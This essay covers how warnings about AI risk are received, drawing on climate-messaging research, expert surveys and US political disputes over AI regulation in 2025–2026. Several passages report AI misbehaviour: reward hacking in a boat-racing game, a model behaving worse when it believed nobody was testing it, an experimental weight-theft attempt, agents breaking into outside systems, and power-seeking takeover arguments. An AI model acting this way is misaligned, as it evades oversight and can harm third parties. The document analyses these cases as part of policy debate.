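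Climate change resembles AI risk more closely than smoking does, because nobody can stop it alone. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) compared ways of encouraging people in 63 countries to act on climate change. *The International Climate Psychology Collaboration*, which describes the data, reports that the experiment covered 11 interventions and 59,508 eligible participants. Messages of doom affected people's willingness to share information differently from their willingness to make an effort. It is therefore a mistake to judge an alarming message about AI by how widely people share it, since sharing may be a poor sign of whether they will do any work.

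Practical information can also fail. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, a later comparison of the same type, found that telling people the size of their own carbon footprint did not change their behaviour, although large environmental organisations promote the method. A critic who wants warnings to be constructive therefore can't assume that any practical suggestion will work.

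Both climate experiments concern a danger whose main remedies people have discussed for decades. Experts still disagree about whether AI poses a danger and what would reduce it, so the public may respond differently. Hoes and Gilardi asked their participants about AI policies and a petition for responsible development. Those questions bear more directly on fatalism, but the article reports only the ratings of AI's effects.

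### When people dislike the remedy

Adding a remedy to a warning can make some people less willing to believe the warning. In 2014 the psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay published experiments on what they called *solution aversion*, the tendency to deny a problem because one dislikes the proposed solution. In one experiment, Americans read a scientific forecast of global warming along with a policy for dealing with it. Among Republicans, 55% accepted the forecast when the policy relied on the free market, but 22% did when it relied on government regulation. Democrats' answers hardly changed. The effect also appeared among people who favoured gun control, who were more likely to play down the problem of violent burglary when the proposed solution was looser gun laws.

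A proposal to halt AI development could easily provoke the same reaction. Someone who first hears about the danger from an article recommending airstrikes on data centres has a strong reason to hope that the danger is imaginary. This gives some support to the Center for AI Safety's decision to publish a one-sentence statement that proposed no remedy. It also complicates the usual advice that critics should offer specific proposals, because a specific proposal may lose listeners who would have accepted a warning alone.

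Solution aversion may be partly rational, since a reader who thinks a remedy foolish may reasonably trust the writer's judgement less on other matters. People who already want to restrain technology companies may also make the opposite mistake and accept a forecast of disaster too easily. Campbell and Kay chose subjects on which American parties had held firm positions for years, so their results show that solution aversion can happen but don't establish how often it happens with AI.

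### How often warnings are false

Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 alleged false alarms about health and the environment and found that only four were genuine. Their review, published by the European Environment Agency in 2013, is relevant to AI because critics of AI warnings often cite earlier scares that came to nothing. The review counted a case as a genuine false alarm if governments had regulated a hazard and the regulation later proved unnecessary. The four cases were the 1976 swine flu scare in the United States, saccharin, food irradiation and a blight of American maize. In many of the others, the danger was real, scientists had not yet settled the question, or governments had never acted on the alarm.

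Hansen and Tickner started from examples that critics of precaution had supplied, so they showed that such lists are unreliable, not that only four warnings in 88 are false. To find out how often warnings are false, someone would need to collect them before knowing how they turned out. The definition also excludes false alarms that governments ignored, even though these may have damaged the credibility of the people who raised them.

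Popular comparisons with AI are often inaccurate too. At a conference in December 2024, the investor Sarah Guo said that people had once thought trains and electricity would end the world. Victorian doctors did worry that the motion of trains drove passengers mad, and New Yorkers were angry about electrical wires that killed people, but neither group expected human extinction. A better comparison is the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists agreed that the collider was safe and could explain why, but AI researchers have not agreed that AI is safe.

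### Have AI safety advocates cried wolf?

At the same conference, Kevin Roose, a technology columnist for the *New York Times*, said that AI safety advocates had "a crying wolf problem", because companies kept releasing systems and the world had not ended. Whether he was right depends on what the advocates had predicted.

| Warning or proposal | What it committed its authors to | Has it failed? |
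|---|---|---|
| OpenAI delays the release of GPT-2, 2019 | Misinformation and similar misuse were possible | It did not predict a catastrophe |
| Pause letter, 2023 | Risks serious enough to justify a pause | It gave no date |
| Yudkowsky's article in TIME, 2023 | Superintelligence built under present conditions will kill everyone | The condition has not arisen |
| Hinton's forecast, 2023 | AI more intelligent than people within 5 to 20 years | Not before 2043 |

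None of these is a failed prediction of catastrophe. When someone publicly asked on Twitter for a specific prediction that had failed, nobody offered one, although fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and many of them probably sympathised with the advocates. People can call for regulation without predicting catastrophe, just as they can want a fire alarm in a school without predicting that the school will burn down, but critics often treat such calls as predictions.

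Some advocates have nevertheless made proposals that critics can use against them. In 2023 the Future Society, a non-profit organisation that works on AI policy, proposed strict rules for models trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁶ operations, arguing that such models could pose an existential risk if badly misaligned. Anyone could already download a Meta model that exceeded the lower limit. Proposing a limit that existing, apparently harmless models exceed makes an organisation look unable to tell which systems are dangerous, even though a proposal is not a forecast.

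Others have exaggerated the evidence. One Twitter account posted that Anthropic had caught its model Claude trying to steal its own weights, without explaining that researchers had set this up as an experiment. One of those researchers tried to correct the impression. The charge of alarmism is fair here, whether or not AI later proves dangerous.

How much safe years count against a warning depends on the probability and timescale it gave. Suppose Anna gives AI a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within twenty years, and Ben gives it a 90% chance within five, with the risk spread evenly over each period. Anna's forecast implies a 98.5% chance that the first three years will be safe, so three safe years are almost no evidence against it. Ben's forecast implies only a 46% chance. Three safe years are therefore about twice as likely if a complete sceptic is right as they are if Ben is right,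 so people should start to trust Ben less.

A person who gives no date avoids this test. Yudkowsky has repeatedly declined to say when he expects superintelligence. He may be right that nobody can know, but outsiders have little reason to trust a forecaster if no amount of uneventful time can count against the forecast. One safety advocate has said that the charge of crying wolf will be fair if no AI capable of disempowering humanity has appeared by about 2035. More advocates could name a date, even if they attached only a probability to it.

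### What experts disagree about

The warnings are neither refuted nor confirmed, and informed people judge them very differently. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics, and found two clusters of opinion. Some experts think of AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, while others expect advanced AI to behave more like an agent that tries to preserve itself.

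The clusters overlap more than their names imply. Seventy-seven percent of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. If everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth held both views. Only 17% thought that safety work often slows progress and wastes time.

Field attributes scepticism mainly to unfamiliarity with AI safety concepts. About 63% of his respondents had never heard of *instrumental convergence* or knew only the name. It is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Among respondents who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

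The evidence for this explanation is weaker than Field's conclusion suggests. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated only weakly (−0.23) with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. The direction of causation is also unclear, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about AI safety. About a tenth of the sample were safety researchers, whom Field had found mostly through an AI safety fellowship.

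He also ran a small experiment in which respondents read an extract by Stuart Russell, Bill Joy's essay from 2000, a vivid scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or an ordinary news article about AI. Their opinions barely changed, whichever text they read. The result does not support the hope that showing sceptics the arguments would change their minds, though the reading took only a few minutes and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey. The low response rate, about 10%, is another reason for caution, since experts who cared about the subject may have been more likely to reply.

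Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the arguments guests made about AI in 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's interview podcast from 2018 to March 2026. The models extracted each conclusion and the claims supporting it, including claims the speaker left unstated. Of the 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral.

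The researchers then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones and looked for root disagreements, which do not depend on another disagreement. The table compares these root disagreements with the claims speakers on both sides made.

| Type of claim | Share of all claims | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| How causes lead to effects | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| What will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
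| What is true now | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| What is desirable | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| What a term means | 5.5% | 4.1% |

Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy typify the disagreement. Both think human extinction is unacceptable, and they largely agree about present technology. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and he thinks a world with many good AI systems could recover from a failure. Yampolskiy expects systems that modify themselves, and he thinks humanity would get no second chance. Neither view is obviously hysterical or complacent. Evidence about how fast AI improves and how well people can correct it would bear on both.

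Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, so the models seem to have summarised the speakers accurately. But the guests on one podcast are a narrow group, and they may have chosen arguments that suited a technical audience.

Values may also matter more than the table suggests, because Koçak and colleagues studied the arguments people gave, not their reasons for believing them. If solution aversion affects the debate over AI, someone who hates the idea of a halt may not say so, and may instead become more confident that AI will improve slowly. In the table, this would count as a disagreement about the future.

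Koçak and colleagues worry that disputes now based on forecasts could become conflicts of identity. Field had already noticed people online labeling one another "doomers" and "accelerationists".

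## February 2025 to June 2026: the label in American politics

The conflict of identities that Koçak and colleagues feared was under way in Washington by 2025. Earlier critics had mostly said that people who warned about AI were mistaken or had nothing useful to propose. Trump administration officials agreed that the warnings were mistaken and also accused the people making them of seeking their own advantage.

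### Vance in Paris

On 11 February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. According to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he said that building power plants and chip factories would win the AI future and "hand-wringing about safety" would not. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* welcomed the speech as a rejection of European-style precautionary regulation.

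Vance mainly argued that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. He gave the example of European data-protection law, which had led some small firms to block European users because they could not afford to comply. He added that companies that already led the market were very often the ones demanding the most aggressive regulation of AI. When such a company asks for safety rules, he said, politicians should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. He was therefore already raising the suspicion of self-interest in February, though he did not accuse anyone in particular.

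Vance dismissed worry about what American companies might build, but near the end he said that concerns about safety do not all "go out the window". He promised to protect American chips and AI from theft and to stop hostile governments from acquiring capabilities that threaten Americans. These are safety measures in the sense used here, because a named government acts against a stated risk.

Vance closed by comparing AI to a sabre that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, which he had held the day before. He said such weapons are dangerous in the wrong hands and useful in the right ones. The comparison covers misuse but leaves out the danger that worries Geoffrey Hinton and Eliezer Yudkowsky, since a sabre cannot act against the person holding it. Vance also said, without giving evidence, that AI would never replace human beings. Reassurances like this can go beyond the evidence, just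 as warnings can.

### Clark's "appropriate fear"

In August 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who served as the White House's AI and crypto czar, still treated the warnings as errors. "The Doomer narratives were wrong," he wrote on X (Fortune, 2025). He thought fears of job losses were overhyped, said no uncontrollable superintelligence had appeared, and called the current situation "Goldilocks". It was early to declare the forecasts wrong, because most of the prominent ones had given a later date or none.

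Two months later he changed the accusation in response to a speech by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, at a conference in Berkeley. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) compared humanity to a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom, then turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair. Clark believed that people who turned on the light in 2025 would find real creatures, which were powerful and somewhat unpredictable AI systems. He also believed that some people were spending a great deal of money to persuade everyone that these were only clothes.

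As evidence, Clark cited an AI system that he and Dario Amodei had described in 2016, when both worked at OpenAI. The system had learned to play a boat-racing video game. It earned points for hitting targets along the course, so it stopped racing and drove in circles through the same targets, repeatedly setting its boat on fire. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Amodei co-wrote that year, describes this kind of fault, called reward hacking. Clark thought that training a language model to be helpful raises the same difficulty. He also reported that Anthropic's newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed more signs of *situational awareness*: it sometimes acted as if it knew it was an AI tool. He added that AI systems had begun to write significant parts of the software used to build their successors, but acknowledged that they were not yet improving themselves.

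His language was more certain than the boat race or the tests of Sonnet 4.5 could support. He was "sure" that the pile of clothes was coming to life, and he wrote that a system that helps design its successor will "surely" come to think independently about how it would like to be designed. In a note added after the speech, he said his policy ideas did not depend on whether AI systems were truly self-aware, which makes it harder to see why he described them as coming to life. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues, who list quasi-religious language among the signs of a technopanic, could fairly have quoted these sentences.

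They would have had more trouble with his remedies. Clark wanted AI companies to listen to labour groups, social groups and religious leaders, and he wanted the public to force the companies to publish what they knew. He said people anxious about jobs should demand economic data, and people anxious about children or mental health should make the companies monitor for harm and share the results. He did not ask for a halt, but he did expect a crisis, which he observed would give policymakers "air cover" for more ambitious measures. Clark gave this as a reason to have policy ideas and reporting rules ready beforehand, though a suspicious reader could take it as a plan to exploit a crisis.

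### The accusation of regulatory capture

Sacks replied on 14 October that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture occurs when rules are shaped to serve the firms they are supposed to restrain.

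Companies sometimes benefit from regulation of their own industry. Suppose a safety law costs every AI developer $5 million a year. A company with $5 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $10 million would spend half. The large company might welcome the law even if it made nobody safer, and frightening the public would be one way to get it passed.

Whether Anthropic was doing this depends partly on which laws it supported. Amodei, its chief executive, later wrote that the company had tried to exempt smaller firms unlikely to build frontier models when it helped craft California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Such an exemption removes most of the advantage in the example. But Anthropic could still gain an advantage over its large competitors, because SB 53 requires developers to publish safety frameworks and Anthropic had already published one in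 2023. Similarly, a restaurant owner with a clean kitchen has a selfish reason to support city kitchen inspections, but the inspections still benefit customers.

Sacks had another argument that did not depend on Anthropic's motives. The White House had supported a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws because it thought fifty sets of rules would cause chaos and slow innovation, according to Axios' *New AI battle* (2025). Anthropic considered the moratorium "too blunt" and endorsed a major California bill after the proposal failed in Congress. Amodei replied in Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025) that he too preferred a single national standard and had proposed one months earlier, but the company was unwilling to wait for Congress. This is an ordinary disagreement about which level of government should act, and a start-up that has to hire lawyers in several states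 has a real complaint even if everyone at Anthropic is sincere.

Sacks also thought that excessive caution would help China, which he called the only other country with the talent, resources and expertise to beat the United States in AI, according to Fortune (2025). Improve the News' *David Sacks Says AI Threat is 'Orwellian' Not Existential* reports that he worried more about AI being used for control than about the end of humanity. He therefore thought that people were exaggerating some dangers and overlooking another, and that Anthropic profited from the exaggeration.

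The evidence on whether Clark was sincere is thin but favours him. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, concluded from years of covering corporate claims that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". That is one journalist's judgement, but some of Anthropic's harshest critics shared it. Liron Shapira, a commentator who thinks AI companies are endangering everyone, agreed that the company's employees were genuinely worried. He argued that this made matters worse, because a company that voices concern and keeps building makes it seem acceptable for anyone to build. Sacks, by contrast, thought Anthropic's behaviour showed that its fear was false.

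The charge of capture concerns the speaker, unlike the older charges of overstatement, missing remedies and extreme remedies. Critics can also use it against people who meet the demand for constructive proposals. They can accuse a company of hype if it warns of disaster without proposing anything, and of capture if it warns and proposes a law. A company can avoid both charges only by keeping quiet, and then the public loses the testimony of the people who know most about the systems. It is better to judge a proposed rule by what it would do, who would pay for it, and whether people with nothing to gain also support it.

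The test of motive also applies to everyone involved. Axios asked whether Sacks was being hypocritical, since he and others on the White House AI team came from wealthy technology interests. It asked the same about Anthropic, which expressed fear of AI while raising billions to advance it. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that in November Sacks blamed hostility to AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", which he linked to $1 billion of funding. In his speech, Clark had made much the same complaint about money on the other side.

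### A partisan label

The dispute soon became partisan. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, argued that the AI safety lobby had traditionally allied with the left and was angry about losing influence. He counted effective altruists as part of that lobby. Their movement tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much research on AI risk. Sacks complained that Anthropic had consistently positioned itself as a foe of the administration. Amodei had publicly supported Kamala Harris for president, which made the complaint easier to believe.

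Clark told Bloomberg that he found the criticism "perplexing", according to eWeek's *White House and Anthropic Clash Over AI Regulation*. Amodei answered on 21 October in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He listed ways the company agreed with the administration, including government contracts, support for its AI Action Plan and the hiring of former Trump officials. He also strongly endorsed Vance's recent remarks about maximising the good that AI does and minimising the bad. Few people would disagree with those remarks, so endorsing them did not settle any question about regulation. A company accused of exaggerating a danger would normally answer with evidence about the danger, so Amodei's list shows how the accusation had harmed Anthropic.

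Fortune (2026) reported that by January 2026 Sacks was warning that pessimism could make America lose the AI race. Yet in April the White House described a meeting with Anthropic as "productive and constructive". Bloomberg's *Anthropic Meeting Was Productive, White House Says* (2026) reported that the two sides had discussed how to balance innovation and safety, and the challenges of scaling the technology, apparently a reference to Anthropic's new model Mythos. The administration was also moving to give government agencies access to Mythos. Once there was a particular system to discuss, the administration could evidently talk about safety with a company that its AI czar had accused of fear-mongering six months earlier.

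### Amodei draws his own line

Between those two events, Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), a long essay on the dangers of AI in which he too criticised doomers. He used "doomerism" for the belief that doom is inevitable, which he considered false and self-fulfilling, and more generally for thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. He thought some of the least sensible voices had become the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, often through sensational social media accounts. In his view, they used language reminiscent of religion or science fiction and demanded extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. He wrote that this made a backlash inevitable, and that by 2026 politicians were thinking mainly about opportunity, although the real danger had come much closer.

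Amodei thought that *powerful AI*, meaning systems smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields and able to work alone for weeks, might be only one or two years away. He asked readers to imagine 50 million such geniuses appearing in a data centre, and said that a competent security official might call this the most serious threat in a century. They might turn against humanity, or obey terrorists or dictators. Even if they were peaceful, they could put huge numbers of people out of work. He quoted Bill Joy's warning from 2000 that new technologies would give extreme individuals the power to cause mass destruction.

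Amodei disagreed with the more pessimistic writers about how AI might threaten humanity. They argue that gaining power helps with almost any goal, so a system trained on many tasks will learn to seek power and eventually take it from people. Amodei thought they mistook a vague argument about incentives for proof. He wrote that they assume a model pursues only one narrow goal, whereas real models pick up many humanlike personalities from the text they learn from. He preferred a weaker claim that he found easier to defend. In his view, training produces strange behaviour in unpredictable ways, some of that behaviour will be persistent and destructive, and in a sufficiently capable system it could threaten everyone.

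His remedies followed from this uncertainty. He thought companies should get better at training models to have good values, study what happens inside them, monitor how they behave in use and publish the problems they find. Governments should begin with laws that require such openness, such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act. He wanted rules to be simple and no more burdensome than necessary, because they would bind companies that doubted the danger and might be right, and because badly designed tests could waste time without making anyone safer. He saw a decent chance that much stronger action would eventually be justified, but only if there was stronger evidence of "imminent, concrete danger" and enough detail to write rules that would address it.

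This standard reasonably requires anyone who wants to impose large burdens on others to have proportionate evidence, which can be checked. The complaint about religious or fictional language is much weaker, and it applies to Amodei's own essay, which opens with a scene from the film *Contact* and describes AI as a rite of passage for humanity. Amodei also didn't name the people he was criticizing, so readers cannot check whether they lacked evidence. Three months after Sacks accused Amodei's company of fear-mongering, Amodei applied a similar label to people more worried than he was.

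### Mowshowitz's reply

In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought Amodei's essay was good in many respects and useful for readers new to the subject. But he objected that Amodei was narrowing the range of acceptable actions and "striking down anyone who speaks too plainly". He summarised Amodei's message as a warning that AI might kill everyone and that people should take this seriously, but not too seriously, and should avoid saying it too bluntly or asking for anything too costly.

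Mowshowitz considered "doomerism" a slur and explained the backlash differently from Amodei. He argued that powerful economic interests had organised it, and that the passage of time had helped them because people saw that they had not died yet and concluded that the danger was overblown. Neither he nor Amodei offered much evidence about the cause. Mowshowitz conceded that the worried side had made mistakes, including the 2023 pause letter and bills that set their limits on computing power too low. He still thought that most of its members had been remarkably restrained, and that this restraint had a drawback, because a reluctant reader of Amodei's phrase "autonomy risks" can overlook that it includes an AI takeover. Critch and Krueger had worried about the same kind of reticence.

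Mowshowitz also accused Amodei of misrepresenting the pessimists' argument, and was largely right. He quoted Yudkowsky's explanation that writers describe a machine with a single goal only because it is easier to analyse. Power would also be useful to a machine with a hundred goals, so showing that real models have complicated motives does not refute the argument. Amodei could answer that some motives, such as a strong respect for human decisions, would keep a model from taking power even when power would be useful. It is more useful to ask whether training can reliably instil such motives than to ask how many goals a model has.

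Mowshowitz agreed with Amodei on more than the tone of his reply suggests. He accepted that governments should intervene as precisely as possible, as long as they do enough, and that very costly measures need better evidence and wider agreement. He was less convinced than Amodei that powerful AI might come soon, and gave it less than a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. They disagreed about which measures were precise enough. Mowshowitz thought the vetoed California bill SB 1047 had been, and complained that Anthropic had used the language of caution against it.

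### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rejected the picture of AI that both men relied on. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, they described AI as a tool that people can and should control, and denied that keeping control would require "drastic policy interventions" or technical breakthroughs. They presented this as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it. They preferred policies that build resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, to policies that restrict who may have powerful AI.

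This disagreement is clearest for biological weapons. A government can try to keep dangerous models away from terrorists, or it can make attacks harder regardless of the tools terrorists have. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences. Screening would help even against an attacker who had never used AI, so people who disagree about superintelligence can all support it.

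A study that Clark summarised in the same newsletter as his speech shows both the appeal and the limits of resilience. Researchers from Microsoft and other organisations used freely available AI tools to design 76,080 variants of 72 proteins of concern, without making any in a laboratory, and tested whether screening software would recognise the genetic sequences. The software worked well on the natural proteins but missed some of the redesigned ones. The researchers helped to patch it, but it still missed some variants that looked likely to work. Since anyone could already obtain the design tools, restricting access would have come too late, and better screening was the practical response. However, the software's makers discovered the gaps only because somebody tested for them.

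Resilience relies on trial and error, as LeCun's turbojet argument does, so both are weak against a single failure from which nobody recovers. Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect AI to cause such a failure, so their policy depends on a forecast as much as Yudkowsky's does.

These standards would lead to different verdicts on the same proposals. Better DNA screening passes all of them. Laws that make companies publish their tests are a sensible start by Amodei's standard but too little by Mowshowitz's. MIRI's draft treaty, which would ban large training runs, fails Amodei's standard for now because it demands too much given present evidence, though he could accept strong measures later. By Narayanan and Kapoor's standard, the treaty is a drastic intervention that a normal technology does not need. Neither objection implies that the treaty is vague or that its supporters have offered no proposal.

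### Is it neutral to wait for evidence?

Harlan Stewart, another critic whom Mowshowitz quoted, complained that AI companies demand definitive proof that their project will destroy the world before they change course, when they ought to show that it won't. This exaggerates Amodei's position, since he already supported some laws and asked for stronger evidence, not certainty. But Stewart was right that someone has to bear the burden of proof while the evidence is incomplete, and that companies keep building in the meantime.

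A simple calculation shows what is at stake. Let *p* be the chance that AI will cause a disaster unless governments adopt strong rules, *H* the harm from the disaster, *C* the cost of the rules, and *q* the chance that convincing evidence of a real danger arrives in time to adopt them. Suppose that the rules always work and that there are no false alarms. Acting now costs *C*. Waiting costs, on average,

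*pqC* + *p*(1 − *q*)*H*,

because governments pay for the rules if the evidence comes in time and suffer the disaster if it does not. Suppose *p* is 10%, *H* is 1,000 and *C* is 20, in any unit.

| Chance that evidence comes in time | Average cost of waiting | Cost of acting now |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 80% | 21.6 | 20 |
| 50% | 51 | 20 |

With these numbers, waiting is better only if the chance of a timely warning is above about 82%. For someone who puts the risk of disaster at 0.1%, waiting is better even if that chance is only 50%, because the expected loss from waiting is then about 0.5. The case for waiting therefore depends on the danger being small or becoming apparent early.

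The example also shows the best argument for Amodei's order of events. Laws that force companies to disclose problems impose little burden, and they make a timely warning more likely. If they raised the chance of one from 70% to 90%, the average loss from waiting would fall from 31.4 to 11.8, and waiting would become the better choice. Limited rules can therefore be useful in their own right, because they produce the information governments need to decide whether to adopt stronger ones.

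Yet Amodei's own essay gives reasons to doubt that the warning would come in time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognise some of Anthropic's safety tests as tests. When researchers altered another model's internal workings so that it believed nobody was testing it, it behaved worse. Amodei concluded that this awareness makes any testing before release much less certain, and wrote that some of the problems hidden in training might become evident only when it was too late. Legislation is also slow. California took 19 months from the introduction of SB 1047 to the signing of the milder SB 53, about as long as Amodei thought the world might have before powerful AI arrived.

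Acting early can also do irreversible harm. Patients may die while a halt delays a treatment, and governments rarely repeal a regulation as soon as it proves useless. Rules written before anyone understands the danger may also miss it, which was part of Newsom's objection to SB 1047. These are good reasons to avoid strong rules when the risk is very small, but they don't make waiting the safe default when the risk is large.

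Governments could shorten the delay without acting before they have the evidence. They could pass the stronger rules in advance and specify what would trigger them, or build the means to halt development, as Barnett and Scher proposed. Either course requires someone to define sufficient evidence beforehand, and Amodei's "imminent, concrete danger" is open to much dispute. Anthropic had tried to define such triggers for itself, but a month after the essay appeared it dropped its pledge to pause. By September Amodei had decided that the whole industry needed to slow down.

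## July to December 2026: AI companies ask to slow down and are called alarmist

By the summer of 2026, AI agents being tested at several companies had broken into outside computer systems. Over the following months, employees and chief executives of those companies asked for ways to slow the technology down. Critics accused them of alarmism, as they had previously accused campaigners and academics.

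### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published a short letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at first, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*, and soon more than 1,200. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. They asked the United States government to support international work on "technical and governance tools" for controlling the speed of this research.

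The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that the signatories did not ask anyone to stop or pause. They wanted governments to create a way to slow AI development and left open when to use it. Barnett and Scher had made a similar argument for their Off Switch in 2025.

The signatories blamed competition for the lack of a way to slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two sides would both gain by cooperating, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Here is an example with invented scores for two companies, A and B.

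| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 4 |
| A races | A 4, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

If B slows down, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing down. So A races, B does the same for the same reason, and each gets 1 when both could have had 3 by slowing down. A penalty of 2 points for racing would make slowing down the better choice in both cases. But nobody can impose the penalty without a way to detect racing, and the letter asked for tools of this kind.

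People with very different views signed the letter. Dean Ball, who had criticised the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence for naming no mechanism, had since joined OpenAI. He did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but thought failing to plan for it "would be negligent". His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, while another OpenAI employee who signed said he was against stopping. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also signed, and both companies endorsed the letter. According to a count quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the signatories made up about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's.

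Fortune (2026) called the letter's wording "notably careful and slightly vague", and the letter does not name any tools. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed it, suggested starting with laws that make companies disclose more about how they train and internally use their best models, followed by international agreements that each side can verify. MIRI's draft treaty had already described several such tools, including chip registers and inspections.

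Nate Soares, MIRI's president, complained that the letter was "softpedaling". The letter's first sentence says that AI could create a dramatically better future but that this "is not guaranteed". Soares argued that if experts disagreed over whether a bridge had a 2% or a 90% chance of collapsing, officials would close it at once, and its engineers would not open their statement by praising the commute. He also thought "emerging risks" was ambiguous, because readers would think of hacking incidents while many signatories meant the end of human control.

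Mowshowitz agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate but defended it, arguing that a blunter letter would have had fewer signatures. The Center for AI Safety had made the same trade-off in 2023 with its one-sentence statement on extinction, though that statement, unlike the new letter, didn't assign a task to anyone.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei went further on 12 September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. In January he had criticised "doomerism" and wanted strong evidence of danger before strong rules. One reason he gave for slowing down was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He also thought the break-ins showed what a more capable group of agents with the same faults might do. He feared that within six to twelve months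 such a group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

- Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
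- The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei took the idea from banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors inside a bank alongside its employees.

Amodei still thought the 2023 pause proposal had made little sense, because nobody could have used the extra time well. He wrote that studying the dangers of advanced AI with the models of that year was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Models could now deceive, cheat and hack, so he thought researchers had plenty to learn from them and that another year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is a fair point about technical research, and opponents of the pause made a similar one in 2023. It is weaker as a criticism of the whole letter,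 because the signatories also wanted time to set up outside audits and shared safety protocols, much the same institutions Amodei was asking for three years later.

Amodei insisted that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. The difference may be small in practice. If companies agree to limit the rate of progress, a company that reaches the limit early has to wait, which is effectively a pause.

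Sam Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither had endorsed the whole plan. The third step quickly ran into trouble because it is hard to ask a rival to join a slowdown while trying to keep it behind. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that Amodei wanted any slowdown to preserve America's lead and supported limits on selling advanced chips to China. Alberto (2026), in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reported that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI development.

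### The White House Accord

President Trump rejected a slowdown, but on 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

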